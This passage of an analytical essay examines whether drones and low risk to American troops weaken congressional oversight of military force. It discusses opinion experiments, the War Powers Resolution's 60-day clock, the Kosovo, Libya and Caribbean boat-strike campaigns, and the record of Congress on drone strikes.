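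Unmanned aircraft may well lead to more confrontations while making each one less likely to become a war. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how many more confrontations there are. The effect on oversight is easier to predict. Commanders have less reason to retaliate for a lost drone than for a lost pilot, but legislators also have less reason to ask what the aircraft was doing there, because no constituent has lost a relative.

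### What officials did with a cheap option

Policymakers who could order drone flights seem to have found them tempting. Schulman, who had worked in the Obama White House and the Defense Department, interviewed people who had advised senior officials, mostly under Obama. Nearly all of them said policymakers valued drones for their low cost, which included political trouble and the risk to personnel and civilians as well as money. One said, "Without drones we might not undertake this mission; with drones we can do it." These interviews are more direct evidence than a survey of the public, but they rely on advisers' impressions of what officials would have done without drones.

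The same advisers said that senior officials in the executive branch spent a lot of time scrutinizing individual strikes, the intelligence behind them and the risk to civilians. One thought civilian officials had never examined a use of force so closely. But several said that officials spent much less time on whether the strikes were working, what effect they had on the ground, and whether it would be better to do something else or nothing. Low cost evidently did not stop officials from scrutinizing strikes, but it may have led them to examine how to carry out a strike more closely than whether the campaign was worthwhile. Because the advisers had taken part in this process and may have had some interest in defending it, their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

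### Autonomous weapons and newer experiments

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, also keep soldiers out of danger, yet many people dislike them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39 per cent supported it. Opinion shifted when the question supposed another country was building them. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that people who saw other countries as competitors were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons. Keeping one's own soldiers safe is apparently not enough to make a weapon popular, and fear of a rival may raise support more.

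Newer research supports Walsh's early finding about civilians. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of hypothetical strikes, and found that casualties had the strongest influence on Americans' support. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, people in this study would often accept a much lower chance of success in return for fewer casualties. They also had strong views about particular weapons, and were most supportive of cyber operations, perhaps because these seemed less destructive.

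These results may not apply to every conflict. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 paper on an experiment in several countries, notes that earlier experiments mostly surveyed Americans and often described terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. The Yemen stories have both features, so they are a reasonably good guide to American opinion about strikes on al-Qaeda but a much poorer one to opinion about a war with another state.

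### Approval is not the same as inattention

Voters can put pressure on legislators to examine a military campaign, but a member of Congress gains little by questioning drone strikes that voters approve of. The experiments suggest that the choice of weapon changes public opinion only slightly, and Walsh and Schulzke conclude that it would be decisive only when the public was closely divided. Legislators who never ask about drone strikes therefore probably have other reasons as well.

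Like the experiments on war taxes, the drone experiments measure approval rather than attention. All participants have just read about an attack, and many have also read about its risks and alternatives. Someone who supports a strike after reading this has scrutinized it more than someone who would have opposed it but never heard about it. If lower risk and expense weaken oversight mainly by keeping military action out of the news, these surveys cannot detect the effect, because they begin with a news story.

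Visible oversight may make people more supportive of drone strikes. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 survey experiment in which the public saw strikes as more legitimate when the country carrying them out appeared to be under greater external control. People could even excuse countries for civilian deaths when those countries used strikes for limited battlefield purposes and accepted multilateral constraints. This gives leaders a reason to accept oversight, or to settle for appearing to accept it.

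Another limitation is that most of the experiments ask people whether to begin an attack, before anyone has died. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq had considerable support at first and lost it once the fighting was under way. People who approve of sending paratroopers may change their minds when some of them are killed, whereas a drone campaign can continue for years without such losses. The difference in support between the two could therefore be small on the day of the decision and much larger several years later.

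## How low risk to troops became a reason not to ask Congress

American law requires forces in "hostilities" to withdraw after 60 days unless Congress approves, so a president may need its permission to continue a drone campaign. But lawyers for Barack Obama in 2011 and Donald Trump in 2025 argued that this requirement did not apply, partly or mainly because American forces were in little danger. The government was using low risk to its own forces as a legal reason not to ask Congress at all, whereas people who worry about low-risk action usually expect overseers to lose interest.

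### The 60-day clock

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress and presidents have long argued over the boundary between these powers. In 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War, Congress tried to settle part of the argument by passing the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, a critical essay by a former State Department official, explains how the law works.

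A president who sends forces into actual or clearly imminent hostilities without authority from Congress must report this to Congress within 48 hours. The forces must leave the hostilities within 60 days of that report unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation by statute or extends the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if the forces need them to withdraw safely. The president must also report sending forces equipped for combat into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging such a force, but these reports do not start the 60-day deadline.

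The clock lets Congress end an operation by doing nothing, which matters because many members would rather criticise a war than cast a recorded vote on it. If the clock isn't running, members who want to end the operation have to pass a joint resolution and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto with two-thirds of both chambers. A president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can therefore continue the operation until its funding runs out.

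The 1973 law also let Congress order forces home by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device that let one chamber overturn an official's decision about an immigrant. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Most lawyers have since thought that a concurrent resolution cannot bind the president on war either. Congress responded by creating a procedure for quick votes on joint resolutions, which the president can still veto.

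A great deal therefore depends on what counts as hostilities, and Congress did not define the word in the law.

### When Congress has already agreed

The clock does not run if Congress has authorised the fighting. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed an authorization for use of military force, or AUMF, which let the president use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. This meant al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but the 2001 AUMF did not name them and had no end date. A president who can argue that it covers a new enemy does not need to go back to Congress.

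The legal scholar Laura Dickinson (2018), in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, describes how far presidents have stretched the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF). When the Obama administration began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014, it relied on the 2001 AUMF and a later one for the war in Iraq. The Islamic State was by then fighting al-Qaeda, so the link to the 2001 attacks was tenuous. The United States and its partners carried out more than 3,700 strikes in about ten months. Obama asked Congress for a new authorization, but the request stalled, and Dickinson thinks members accepted the old one to avoid another vote.

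Presidents have needed the low-risk argument mainly for conflicts that no AUMF covered. The most important are Libya and the recent strikes on boats. Kosovo was a precedent that lawyers later reinterpreted.

### From exchanges of fire to an air war

The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its report on the 1973 bill that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word seemed "somewhat broader in scope". It covered both fighting and confrontations in which nobody had fired but there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

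In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower working definition. Hostilities meant that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces", and hostilities were imminent if hostile fire posed a serious risk to American forces. The committee's definition depends on whether armed conflict is happening or close, while the legal adviser's depends on whether anyone is shooting at Americans or may soon do so. In 1975 both definitions would usually have led to the same conclusion, because armies could rarely attack without exposing their own soldiers. They lead to different conclusions when one side can attack from beyond the other's reach.

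President Clinton came close to fighting such a war over Kosovo in 1999. American soldiers had died in Mogadishu in 1993, and Clinton wanted to stop ethnic cleansing by the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević without losing more troops. According to Dickinson, the NATO bombing lasted 78 days, and American aircraft flew 62 per cent of the sorties. No American died in combat, while roughly 500 Yugoslav civilians died.

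The House of Representatives neither approved the war nor stopped it. It tied 213–213 on a resolution authorising the air strikes, rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2, and rejected a resolution to withdraw American forces. But it voted 249–180 to block funding for ground troops. The same members were voting on the same war under the same president, so party rivalry alone cannot explain why the House split evenly on the air strikes but clearly opposed funding ground troops. This makes the votes unusually good evidence that risk to soldiers can lead Congress to restrict military action.

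The Kosovo campaign lasted longer than 60 days. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch from within the Justice Department, argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by providing $12.9 billion to pay for it. The War Powers Resolution appears to rule out that argument, because it bars presidents from treating ordinary funding as permission. Still, the office's lawyers had accepted that they needed Congress's permission. When the office discussed Kosovo again in 2011, it instead emphasised the absence of ground troops. This, it wrote, had avoided the difficulties of withdrawal and the risks of escalation that might make early approval from Congress more necessary.

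Dickinson argues that drones and private contractors together made this kind of low-risk war possible and emboldened presidents to act without Congress. Drones probably played only a small part in Kosovo, where they found targets but dropped no bombs. American losses there were low mainly because Clinton fought the war from the air.

Her point about contractors is stronger. They outnumbered American troops in the Balkans by about 1.5 to 1, and official casualty figures exclude them. When a contractor dies in a soldier's place, the American side has still lost someone, but legislators are less likely to hear about it. Even an armed Predator or Reaper drone could need about 350 people for a 24-hour patrol, many of them contractors, who maintain the aircraft, load its weapons and analyse its video.

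### Libya and the four factors

In March 2011, Obama joined France, Britain and other countries in bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya, which were attacking civilians. The United Nations Security Council had approved the intervention. Obama promised Congress not to send ground troops, except perhaps for search and rescue. The drones were now armed, and Dickinson reports that they carried out 145 strikes in about seven months, almost half of the American total.

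Obama's lawyers had to decide whether he could start the Libya campaign without Congress's approval and whether he could continue it beyond 60 days. On the first question, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that an operation is a war "for constitutional purposes" only if it involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements", which typically expose American personnel to significant risk for a substantial period. It concluded that the Libya campaign was too limited to qualify.

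On continuing it, the office thought that the clock applied. Obama sided with other government lawyers, who argued that four features of the campaign together kept it below the level of hostilities:

- the mission was limited, with American forces supporting NATO under a Security Council resolution;
- American forces faced little danger, partly because there were none on the ground;
- for the same reason, the fighting was unlikely to escalate;
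- the United States was using limited means, mainly strikes on air defences and some drone strikes.

Only the second and third features depend on keeping Americans off the ground, so a president with no allies and no mandate could not have reused the argument unchanged.

Many members of Congress rejected this argument. Just Security notes that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved bipartisan legislation stating that the Libyan operations were hostilities and specifically including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles". The House voted 268 to 145 for a resolution stating that Obama had given no compelling rationale for the operations and asking him to explain himself within 14 days, which he did.

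However, the House also voted against withdrawing from Libya, by 148 to 265, and against authorising the campaign, by 123 to 295. Congress had scrutinised a war that put very few Americans in danger, which counts against the idea that overseers ignore such wars. If the clock had applied, the campaign would have had to end without a majority to authorise it. Under Obama's interpretation the clock did not apply, so the campaign could go on without one, and the bombing continued until Gaddafi died in October.

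Dickinson doubted that Obama's lawyers would have taken the argument much further, but she warned in 2018 that the groundwork now existed for others to do so.

### Drones, distance and the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, the US military destroyed a boat in the southern Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom Trump accused of smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan gang. "No U.S. Forces were harmed in this strike," he wrote in his announcement, according to Just Security's *Timeline of Vessel Strikes and Related Actions* (2025). Two days later he sent Congress a 48-hour report that gave no end date for the operations. On 2 October he notified congressional committees that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, meaning a conflict with armed groups rather than another state.

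Trump relied on his own constitutional powers and had no authorization from Congress, so the 60 days ran out on 3 November. By then the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. Trump did not stop the strikes or ask Congress for approval. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025), a senior official said the law was "understood to apply to placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The strikes came largely from drones launched from naval ships "too far away for the crews of the targeted vessels to endanger American personnel", so the administration argued that they did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'". The head of the Office of Legal Counsel had told a handful of lawmakers much the same the week before.

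Obama's lawyers had combined four factors, while the official relied almost entirely on one. This time there was no NATO operation to support and no Security Council resolution to enforce. This reasoning implies that the president has less need of Congress's permission to keep attacking people when they are less able to defend themselves.

The campaign grew, and roughly four-fifths of its strikes came after the deadline. By 30 November 2026, the news agency UPI had counted 73 disclosed strikes and the Associated Press at least 246 deaths, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another strike on 5 December killed two people and brought the toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

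The first known American death in the wider operation came in February 2026, when a 21-year-old lance corporal fell from a ship. People outside the United States can't vote there, but they can sometimes draw attention to harm from the strikes. Relatives of some of those killed say the dead were fishermen. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one strike, and the families of two Trinidadians killed in another, have sued the administration. Just Security's *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions* (2026) records that the family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that the campaign's second strike had unlawfully killed him.

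### How Congress voted

Congress voted several times on whether to stop the boat strikes or military action against Venezuela. The Congressional Record (2025), Congress's official transcript, gives the Senate's vote tally from October, and its 17 December issue gives two House tallies. The Just Security timeline gives the January tallies.

| Date | Chamber | Subject | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
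| 8 October 2025 | Senate | Boat strikes | 48 | 51 |
| 17 December 2025 | House | Boat strikes | 210 | 216 |
| 17 December 2025 | House | Venezuela | 211 | 213 |
| 8 January 2026 | Senate | Venezuela, vote to advance | 52 | 47 |
| 14 January 2026 | Senate | Venezuela, final vote | 50 | 50 |
| 22 January 2026 | House | Venezuela | 215 | 215 |

A measure fails if a House vote is tied, and Vice President J.D. Vance broke the tie in the Senate. The Senate also considered another resolution on Venezuela in late 2025 but did not approve it, according to a summary for Congress quoted in beSpacific's *Venezuela and US Military Strikes*. The October vote was only on whether to take the resolution out of committee. The two House measures in December were concurrent resolutions, so they probably would not have bound Trump even if both chambers had passed them. On the first anniversary of the strikes,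 senior House Democrats introduced a new resolution to end them, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*.

Members mostly voted with their party. Two Republican senators, Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski, supported the October measure, and one Democrat, John Fetterman, opposed it. Murkowski complained that a briefing that day had not included the legal opinion behind the strikes (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, *Murkowski Votes to Bring War Powers Resolution to the Senate Floor*, 2025).

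The measures on Venezuela did better than those on the boats. The Senate voted 52–47 to advance one five days after American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, and a land war would have put many more Americans at risk than strikes on boats. That fits the idea that Congress is more likely to step in when American troops are at risk, but attacking a country is also a bigger step in other ways. Party pressure then helped to undo the result. Trump said the five Republicans who had voted to advance the measure should never win office again, and two of them switched sides before the final vote.

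Congress did look into the strikes. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asking for his orders and the legal opinions. Both chambers began inquiries into reports that the military had killed survivors of the first strike with a second one. A law signed in December 2025 limited Hegseth to 75 per cent of his travel budget until he gave the armed services committees unedited videos of the strikes and released the orders behind them. But none of these steps required Trump to get permission from Congress.

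The senators objected on different grounds. In the October debate Tim Kaine, a sponsor who mentioned having a child in the Marines, told the Senate that a president who acts alone is asking people to "risk their lives with no national consensus". This is a powerful argument for asking Congress before a ground war, but a president using drones can easily reply that the risk to troops is low. Peter Welch objected that the military had destroyed four boats and killed everyone on board without producing any evidence against them, which would be an objection however safe the attackers were.

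### Does the law depend on danger to Americans?

The text and history of the War Powers Resolution mostly count against the administration. If the drafters chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict", the United States could hardly be in an armed conflict with the cartels without being in hostilities with them. The administration could reply that "armed conflict" has a separate meaning in international law. But Trump chose to describe the strikes as part of an armed conflict, and that description helped to justify killing people whom the authorities would otherwise have had to arrest.

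The law's origins also suggest that Congress had air strikes in mind as well as soldiers on the ground. In 1973, Nixon was bombing Cambodia while Congress tried to cut off the money. Clement Zablocki, one of the law's main authors, said that the executive's "arrogance" in insisting that it could go on bombing had helped the bill. A law that left out air strikes would have missed one of the things that most angered its supporters. This does not quite settle the matter, because the bombers over Cambodia had crews whom an enemy could at least try to shoot down.

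Presidents had previously reported strikes as hostilities even when they involved very little danger to Americans. Clinton did so after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama after hitting radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump after attacking the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. Trump also reported the first boat strike, and the claim that the law didn't apply emerged only as the deadline approached.

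The best case for the administration starts with Congress having left "hostilities" undefined. The executive branch has connected the term to danger from enemy fire since 1975. Congress has had half a century to enact a different definition and has not done so, though some members have proposed one.

A risk-based definition also partly explains why the law sets a withdrawal deadline. A president who has put thousands of soldiers in a hostile country may find it hard to get them out, and their deaths may create pressure to send more. Congress must then choose between continuing the war and abandoning people it is responsible for. A president can end a drone campaign in an afternoon. If the law was meant to keep the country from being trapped in another Vietnam, a campaign that is easy to end is less of a concern.

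The precedents are also weaker than they look. The missile strikes of 1998, 2016, 2017 and 2018 ended quickly, so no president had to decide whether such strikes would start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. In his report on the first boat strike, Trump used the phrase "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", which lets a president inform Congress without conceding that the law requires it.

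These points show that the law is less clear than its defenders would like, but they don't make the administration's interpretation convincing. If a campaign is easy to stop, there is less reason to worry about getting trapped in it, but that doesn't justify letting one person decide for more than a year whom the military may kill. The committee that wrote the law also explained that a confrontation could count as hostilities before anyone had fired, so it can hardly have thought that hostilities required an exchange of fire.

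Drones only partly explain the president's freedom of action, since presidents can evidently find other ways to avoid the law's deadline. Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits* reports that the White House also cited a 1984 opinion by Theodore Olson, then a senior Justice Department lawyer. Olson wrote that the executive branch had held "from the very beginning" that the law did not set a binding limit on the president's authority to deploy forces. In the 2026 war with Iran, the administration argued that a ceasefire had stopped the countdown to the deadline, according to CBS News' *Senate defeats 7th attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. But the low-risk argument gets easier to make as the technology improves.

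### When no person operates the weapon

The boat strikes still involved many members of the armed forces, including the crews of the ships the drones took off from. A future president could instead use contractor-maintained aircraft that fly from American territory, patrol for weeks and choose their own targets. The law applies when a president introduces "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, and it is not obvious that using such aircraft would count.

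One interpretation is that "armed forces" means only people. The law's partial definition of "introduction" offers some support for this, because it covers assigning "members" of the armed forces to accompany or command foreign troops who are fighting. Under this interpretation, an attack by machines alone would not start the 60-day clock or require a 48-hour report of hostilities, such as the one Congress received for the first boat strike. The separate duty to report forces equipped for combat might not cover autonomous weapons either, because they have no crew. The executive branch interprets "equipped for combat" to mean having crew-served weapons, such as mortars and machine guns that need more than one person to operate.

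The other interpretation is that the armed forces are an institution, which enters hostilities whenever it attacks someone, whether or not troops are nearby. Clinton's report on the 1998 missile strikes supports this, since cruise missiles carry no crew. But sailors launched those missiles and people had chosen each target in advance, so the precedent applies better to a weapon with no pilot than to one that selects its own targets.

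The second interpretation is much more sensible. Under the first, a president could destroy another country's army with machines without having to report it to Congress, but would have to report sending a platoon with a mortar to guard an embassy. The law only partly defines "introduction", by listing something it includes, so the definition does not require this result.

However, the 1975 definition could exclude attacks by autonomous weapons. It requires American "units" to exchange fire with enemy units, and a lawyer could argue that a machine is not a unit and that people who cannot reach it are not exchanging fire with it. This could produce odd results. Dickinson describes the Phalanx, a gun on American warships that automatically detects and destroys incoming missiles. If an enemy fired at a ship and the gun responded, the law would apply because there was an exchange of fire and sailors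 were in danger, even though nobody on board chose to shoot. But the law might not apply if an autonomous aircraft attacked a village whose residents could not shoot back.

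## What Congress did about drone strikes, and whether low cost explains it

In 2002 an American drone fired on a car in Yemen, targeting a man suspected of planning the bombing of the USS *Cole*. The strikes later spread to Pakistan and Somalia, and Obama ordered more of them in one year than George W. Bush had in eight. The strikes put almost no Americans in danger. If the third premise is right, and scrutiny falls when the side taking action no longer suffers losses, Congress should have paid this campaign little attention.

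### What members said in public

Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who studied war taxes, and Miles McCain, then a school student, tried to measure that attention in Good Authority's *Congress keeps quiet on U.S. drone policy* (2017). They wrote programs to search the Congressional Record for mentions of drones or unmanned aerial vehicles, divided the results into separate statements, and removed irrelevant ones, such as those about civilian drones in American airspace. They then read the remaining statements and classified each as favouring drones, neutral, or intended to restrict them.

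In every year except 2013, members of Congress made at most 70 restrictive statements, or about one for every eight of the 535 members. Criticism did not rise and fall with the number of strikes. Strikes increased rapidly from 2009, but criticism peaked only in 2013, when some analysts thought the campaign was winding down. Criticism stayed low when Trump increased strikes in 2017.

In 2015 Obama revealed that a drone strike in Pakistan had killed two hostages, an American and an Italian aid worker. The revelation suggested that the government did not always know whom it was killing. Even though an American had died, Congress said little, and Kreps and McCain found only nine restrictive statements that year. But the death of one hostage is very different from the steady loss of soldiers from districts all over the country that made members speak about Iraq.

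Kreps and McCain deliberately left closed sessions out of the count because they were interested in how Congress informs the public. The Record also consists mostly of what members say on the floor, so the count misses much of what they say in open committee hearings. Members can also scrutinise the strikes without opposing them. If a senator asked how the military chooses its targets, Kreps and McCain would probably have classified the question as neutral.

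A bigger problem is that Kreps and McCain had no comparison, because they did not count statements about similar attacks by crewed aircraft. Their figures are good evidence that Congress said little in public about drone strikes, but they don't show that it would have said more if pilots had been in danger.

### What the committees saw in private

Some members of Congress knew a great deal about the strikes. The Senate Intelligence Committee met every month to review them, according to *Unmanned Oversight*, a February 2013 article in The New Republic. In December 2012, House Intelligence Committee chair Mike Rogers told the House that his committee reviewed every air strike on enemy combatants outside the main theatres of war.

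CNAS's *'Congress Perhaps?'* (2018), a report on congressional oversight of drones, describes what the committees received. After each strike, the executive branch sent them a report on the target, location and circumstances, and on whether it believed the strike had hurt civilians. If it thought civilians might have died, it investigated further and sent Congress the results. Officials also testified in closed sessions, presented illustrated summaries of individual strikes and invited members to watch drone crews at work.

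This was probably closer scrutiny than most American bombs and shells have ever received, so removing the risk to pilots did not remove all oversight. Such scrutiny was feasible because there were few strikes. The government counted 473 between January 2009 and the end of 2015, or fewer than six a month, so a committee's staff could read about every one.

However, the committees mostly examined the details of individual strikes. CNAS reports that members asked why the military had struck a particular person at a particular time or used a particular weapon. They asked less often whether the campaign was reducing terrorism, or whether the strikes were helping the targeted groups recruit. Schulman's interviewees described the same imbalance among executive branch officials. CNAS adds that members and staff found the presentations exciting, and that overseers can end up "joining the fan club"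 when they meet an agency only behind closed doors.

The chairs of both intelligence committees strongly supported the strikes. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, said that civilian deaths were much lower than the press reported. She had asked permission to publish the figures but was told they were classified, so the public could not check her claim against them.

Feinstein in turn had to rely on the government. The government estimated in 2016 that the 473 strikes had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants, while outside groups estimated from 200 to more than 900. Officials said they had intelligence showing that some of the people the outside groups had counted as civilians were fighters. But the analysts who made the official estimates worked for the organisations that had carried out the strikes. The outside groups had interviewed witnesses, and Congress had no formal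 process for comparing their evidence with the government's.

No committee saw the whole programme. The appropriations committees knew what the aircraft cost but not what they did on particular missions. The armed services committees knew about military strikes but did not routinely hear about the intelligence agencies' missions. According to CNAS, committees lobbied the executive branch to withhold information from other committees. Micah Zenko, a researcher who had written a report on the strikes, told The New Republic that the two committees responsible for foreign policy had never received a briefing on them. When those committees threatened to withhold funding, he said, the administration told them to go ahead and try.

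### The year Congress made a noise

Members of Congress asked for more than a year to see the legal opinions behind the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who died in a 2011 drone strike in Yemen. The Obama administration refused, saying the opinions were confidential legal advice. Then Obama nominated John Brennan, who had overseen the drone campaign from the White House, to direct the CIA, a post that requires Senate confirmation. On the evening before Brennan's hearing in February 2013, the administration agreed to show the opinions to the intelligence committees.

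In March 2013 Senator Rand Paul delayed the vote on Brennan's nomination by speaking for 13 hours, largely about whether a president could use a drone to kill an American inside the United States. This is why that year stands out in Kreps and McCain's count.

Drone strikes had not become more costly to the United States, but Obama now needed the Senate to approve a nominee, which gave senators leverage. The main question was also about American citizens, although nearly all of the dead were foreigners. Both facts fit the idea that overseers pay attention when their own side has something at stake, though here they feared for citizens' rights rather than reacting to a loss that had already happened. Nobody asked about drone strikes at the hearing on Chuck Hagel, Obama's nominee for defence secretary, although the Pentagon was expected to take over more of the strikes.

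*The Tug-of-War over Drone Strike Oversight* (2023), a study of Congress under Obama, found that a few determined members used Brennan's nomination to get only small changes to oversight and to press Obama to be more open. Ending the CIA's drone programme would have unified oversight of the strikes, but senior leaders in Congress defeated attempts to do so.

Congress went further in January 2014. FAS's *Sen. McCain Blasts Secret Legislation on Drone Policy* reports that a classified part of that year's budget act stopped Obama from moving the CIA's drone operations to the Defense Department. Senator John McCain complained on the Senate floor that he and most of his colleagues had learned about the provision from that morning's *Washington Post*. The Senate passed the act by 72 votes to 26.

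The members who wrote the clause were paying attention to the drone campaign and cared enough about it to overrule the president. They used Congress's control of spending, probably its strongest power, to keep the strikes with the CIA, which human rights groups considered less open than the military. This attention was not apparent from Congress's public statements.

### Secrecy, or a law from 2001?

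Secrecy is the most obvious alternative explanation for Congress's silence. A member who knows about a classified strike cannot describe it to voters, and so has little hope of turning them against it. CNAS argues that this also weakens Congress's control over spending, because a member who votes to cut the campaign's funding cannot fully explain why. The Senate Intelligence Committee held one public hearing in 2012, the fewest in at least 25 years according to the secrecy expert Steven Aftergood.

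But secrecy did not stop Congress from discussing other counterterrorism programmes. The New Republic points out that members had taken up the Bush administration's wiretapping, its harsh interrogations and the prison at Guantánamo Bay. The low-cost explanation does not easily fit the interrogations and the prison either, because Congress discussed them even though they led to hardly any American deaths and mainly harmed foreigners. Discussing these programmes did not necessarily mean restraining the president. Congress in effect authorised the wiretapping, tried and failed to ban the interrogation methods, and helped to keep the prison open.

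Secrecy also can't explain why members said so little in 2015, after Obama himself had announced the hostages' deaths. Congress was partly responsible for the secrecy, as the 2014 clause shows. Secrecy is still a good explanation for why members who attended the monthly reviews rarely shared what they had learned, but it explains less well why the rest of Congress did not demand to know more.

The 2001 AUMF may matter more, since it let presidents carry out the drone strikes without asking Congress for permission. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on a new authorization in 2017, its chairman, Bob Corker, began by agreeing that Trump, like Obama, already had the authority he needed. The Trump administration said it would accept a new AUMF only if it had no end date or geographical limits. Obama had warned that such broad authorizations, combined with a Congress that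 showed little interest in limiting them, could let a president "carry on perpetual wars all over the world".

Comparing the campaigns helps separate the effect of an authorization from the effect of risk. The Libya campaign and the boat strikes put few Americans in danger, but no AUMF covered them, and Congress voted on both within months. The Iraq War had an AUMF but killed thousands of Americans, and Kriner and Shen found that House members gave thousands of speeches about it. The drone strikes had an AUMF and almost no American deaths, and Congress said very little about them.

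The two studies can't be compared exactly, because one counted every speech on a war and the other counted only statements against drones. Still, the pattern suggests that Congress may speak up either because the president has not obtained its permission or because Americans are dying. Neither was true of most drone strikes. If this explanation is right, the lack of American deaths contributed to Congress's silence but would not have been enough to cause it alone.

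### Did members stay quiet for their party?

Party loyalty is a poor explanation for Congress's silence on drones. In 2015 Republicans controlled both chambers under a Democratic president and had a strong political motive to criticize him over the hostages' deaths, but Kreps and McCain found only nine restrictive statements. Rogers, the Republican chairman who defended the strikes in 2012, was supporting a Democratic president's drone campaign. In 2017 Democrats could have attacked Trump for increasing the strikes, but criticism remained low.

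Party loyalty may have weakened oversight somewhat. Democrats who had criticised Bush's conduct of the war on terrorism were now judging a president of their own party, which could explain why those who chaired Senate committees did not press harder. But it does not explain why Republicans were silent too. Most voters approved of the strikes, so neither party had much to gain by objecting.

### Who takes the blame if it goes wrong?

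Fear of blame, which makes members reluctant to vote on wars, may also explain their silence. Hulme expresses this motive in a formal model. A president uses an amount of force *f* against an adversary of strength *t*, and wins with probability *p* = *f*/(*f* + *t*). If winning is worth 1, the president's expected payoff from fighting without Congress's authorization is:

*p* − *sf* − (1 − *p*)*kf*/*β*

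Here *sf* is the cost of fighting. The final term is the chance of losing multiplied by what Hulme calls the "loss responsibility cost", the political punishment for starting a war that goes badly. The punishment is greater when the president has used more force, and smaller when Congress gives the operation more informal support, measured by *β*. Its overall severity is set by *k*. If Congress passes an AUMF, the final term disappears, because Congress then shares the responsibility. But getting one takes time and political favours, and Congress might refuse.

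An authorization therefore makes little difference against a weak enemy. With Hulme's illustrative values (*s* = 0.15, *k* = 0.5 and *β* = 1), a president facing an adversary of strength 0.1 does best to use about 0.70 units of force without an authorization and 0.72 with one. Against an adversary of strength 1.2, the amounts are 0.59 and 1.63. In a small operation, members of Congress can let the president act alone, then share in the success or complain about the failure. They have a good reason to vote only when their approval would change what the president does.

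Hulme tested the model with floor speeches from nearly 200 crises since the Second World War, scoring how much foreign policy leaders in Congress supported the use of force before it began. Presidents who acted without formal approval from Congress nearly always had its leaders' informal support. For example, members of both parties wanted Obama to attack the Islamic State in 2014, but few wanted to vote on it. Jack Kingston, a Republican congressman, said many of his colleagues would rather say, "Just bomb the place and tell us about it later."

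Hulme concludes that Congress has more influence over war than its critics believe, because presidents fear taking all the blame if they act alone. This argument is persuasive for operations that could kill many Americans. President Clinton, who sent troops to Haiti against the wishes of Congress, said privately that "when the first soldier dies I am a dead duck." But Hulme found that presidents sometimes defied Congress when ordering isolated strikes or deployments that put few Americans at risk.

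The model provides a possible explanation. If voters would hardly punish a president for a failed drone strike, *k* is close to zero and the final term, including *β*, almost disappears. The president then has little reason to care what Congress thinks. Blame avoidance therefore complements the low-cost explanation. Members of Congress have a motive to avoid responsibility for any use of force, and low-risk weapons make it easier for the president to proceed without them.

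The speeches are weaker evidence about what happens later, because Hulme measured what members wanted before an operation began, not whether they investigated it afterwards. A campaign that lasts 15 years gives Congress many chances to ask questions, and a member can ask about civilian deaths without taking responsibility for the strikes.

Congress was evidently reluctant to make decisions about war before armed drones existed. In Kosovo, crews flew the bombers, yet Congress neither authorised the war nor ended it. Hulme notes that the campaign had considerable support from both parties, and that House Speaker Dennis Hastert tried to let members express this support without formally authorising the war. The danger to Americans was much greater in Korea, yet in 1950 congressional leaders repeatedly told President Truman not to bother asking for approval to fight there. About 30,000 Americans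 went on to die in combat.

However, members argued openly about Kosovo and held several recorded votes during the bombing. They rarely did anything similar about drone strikes. Danger to pilots may therefore have helped start a debate, even though it did not make Congress decide. It is hard to be sure, because Kosovo was also a highly public war that no AUMF covered.

### A war with costs that voters could feel

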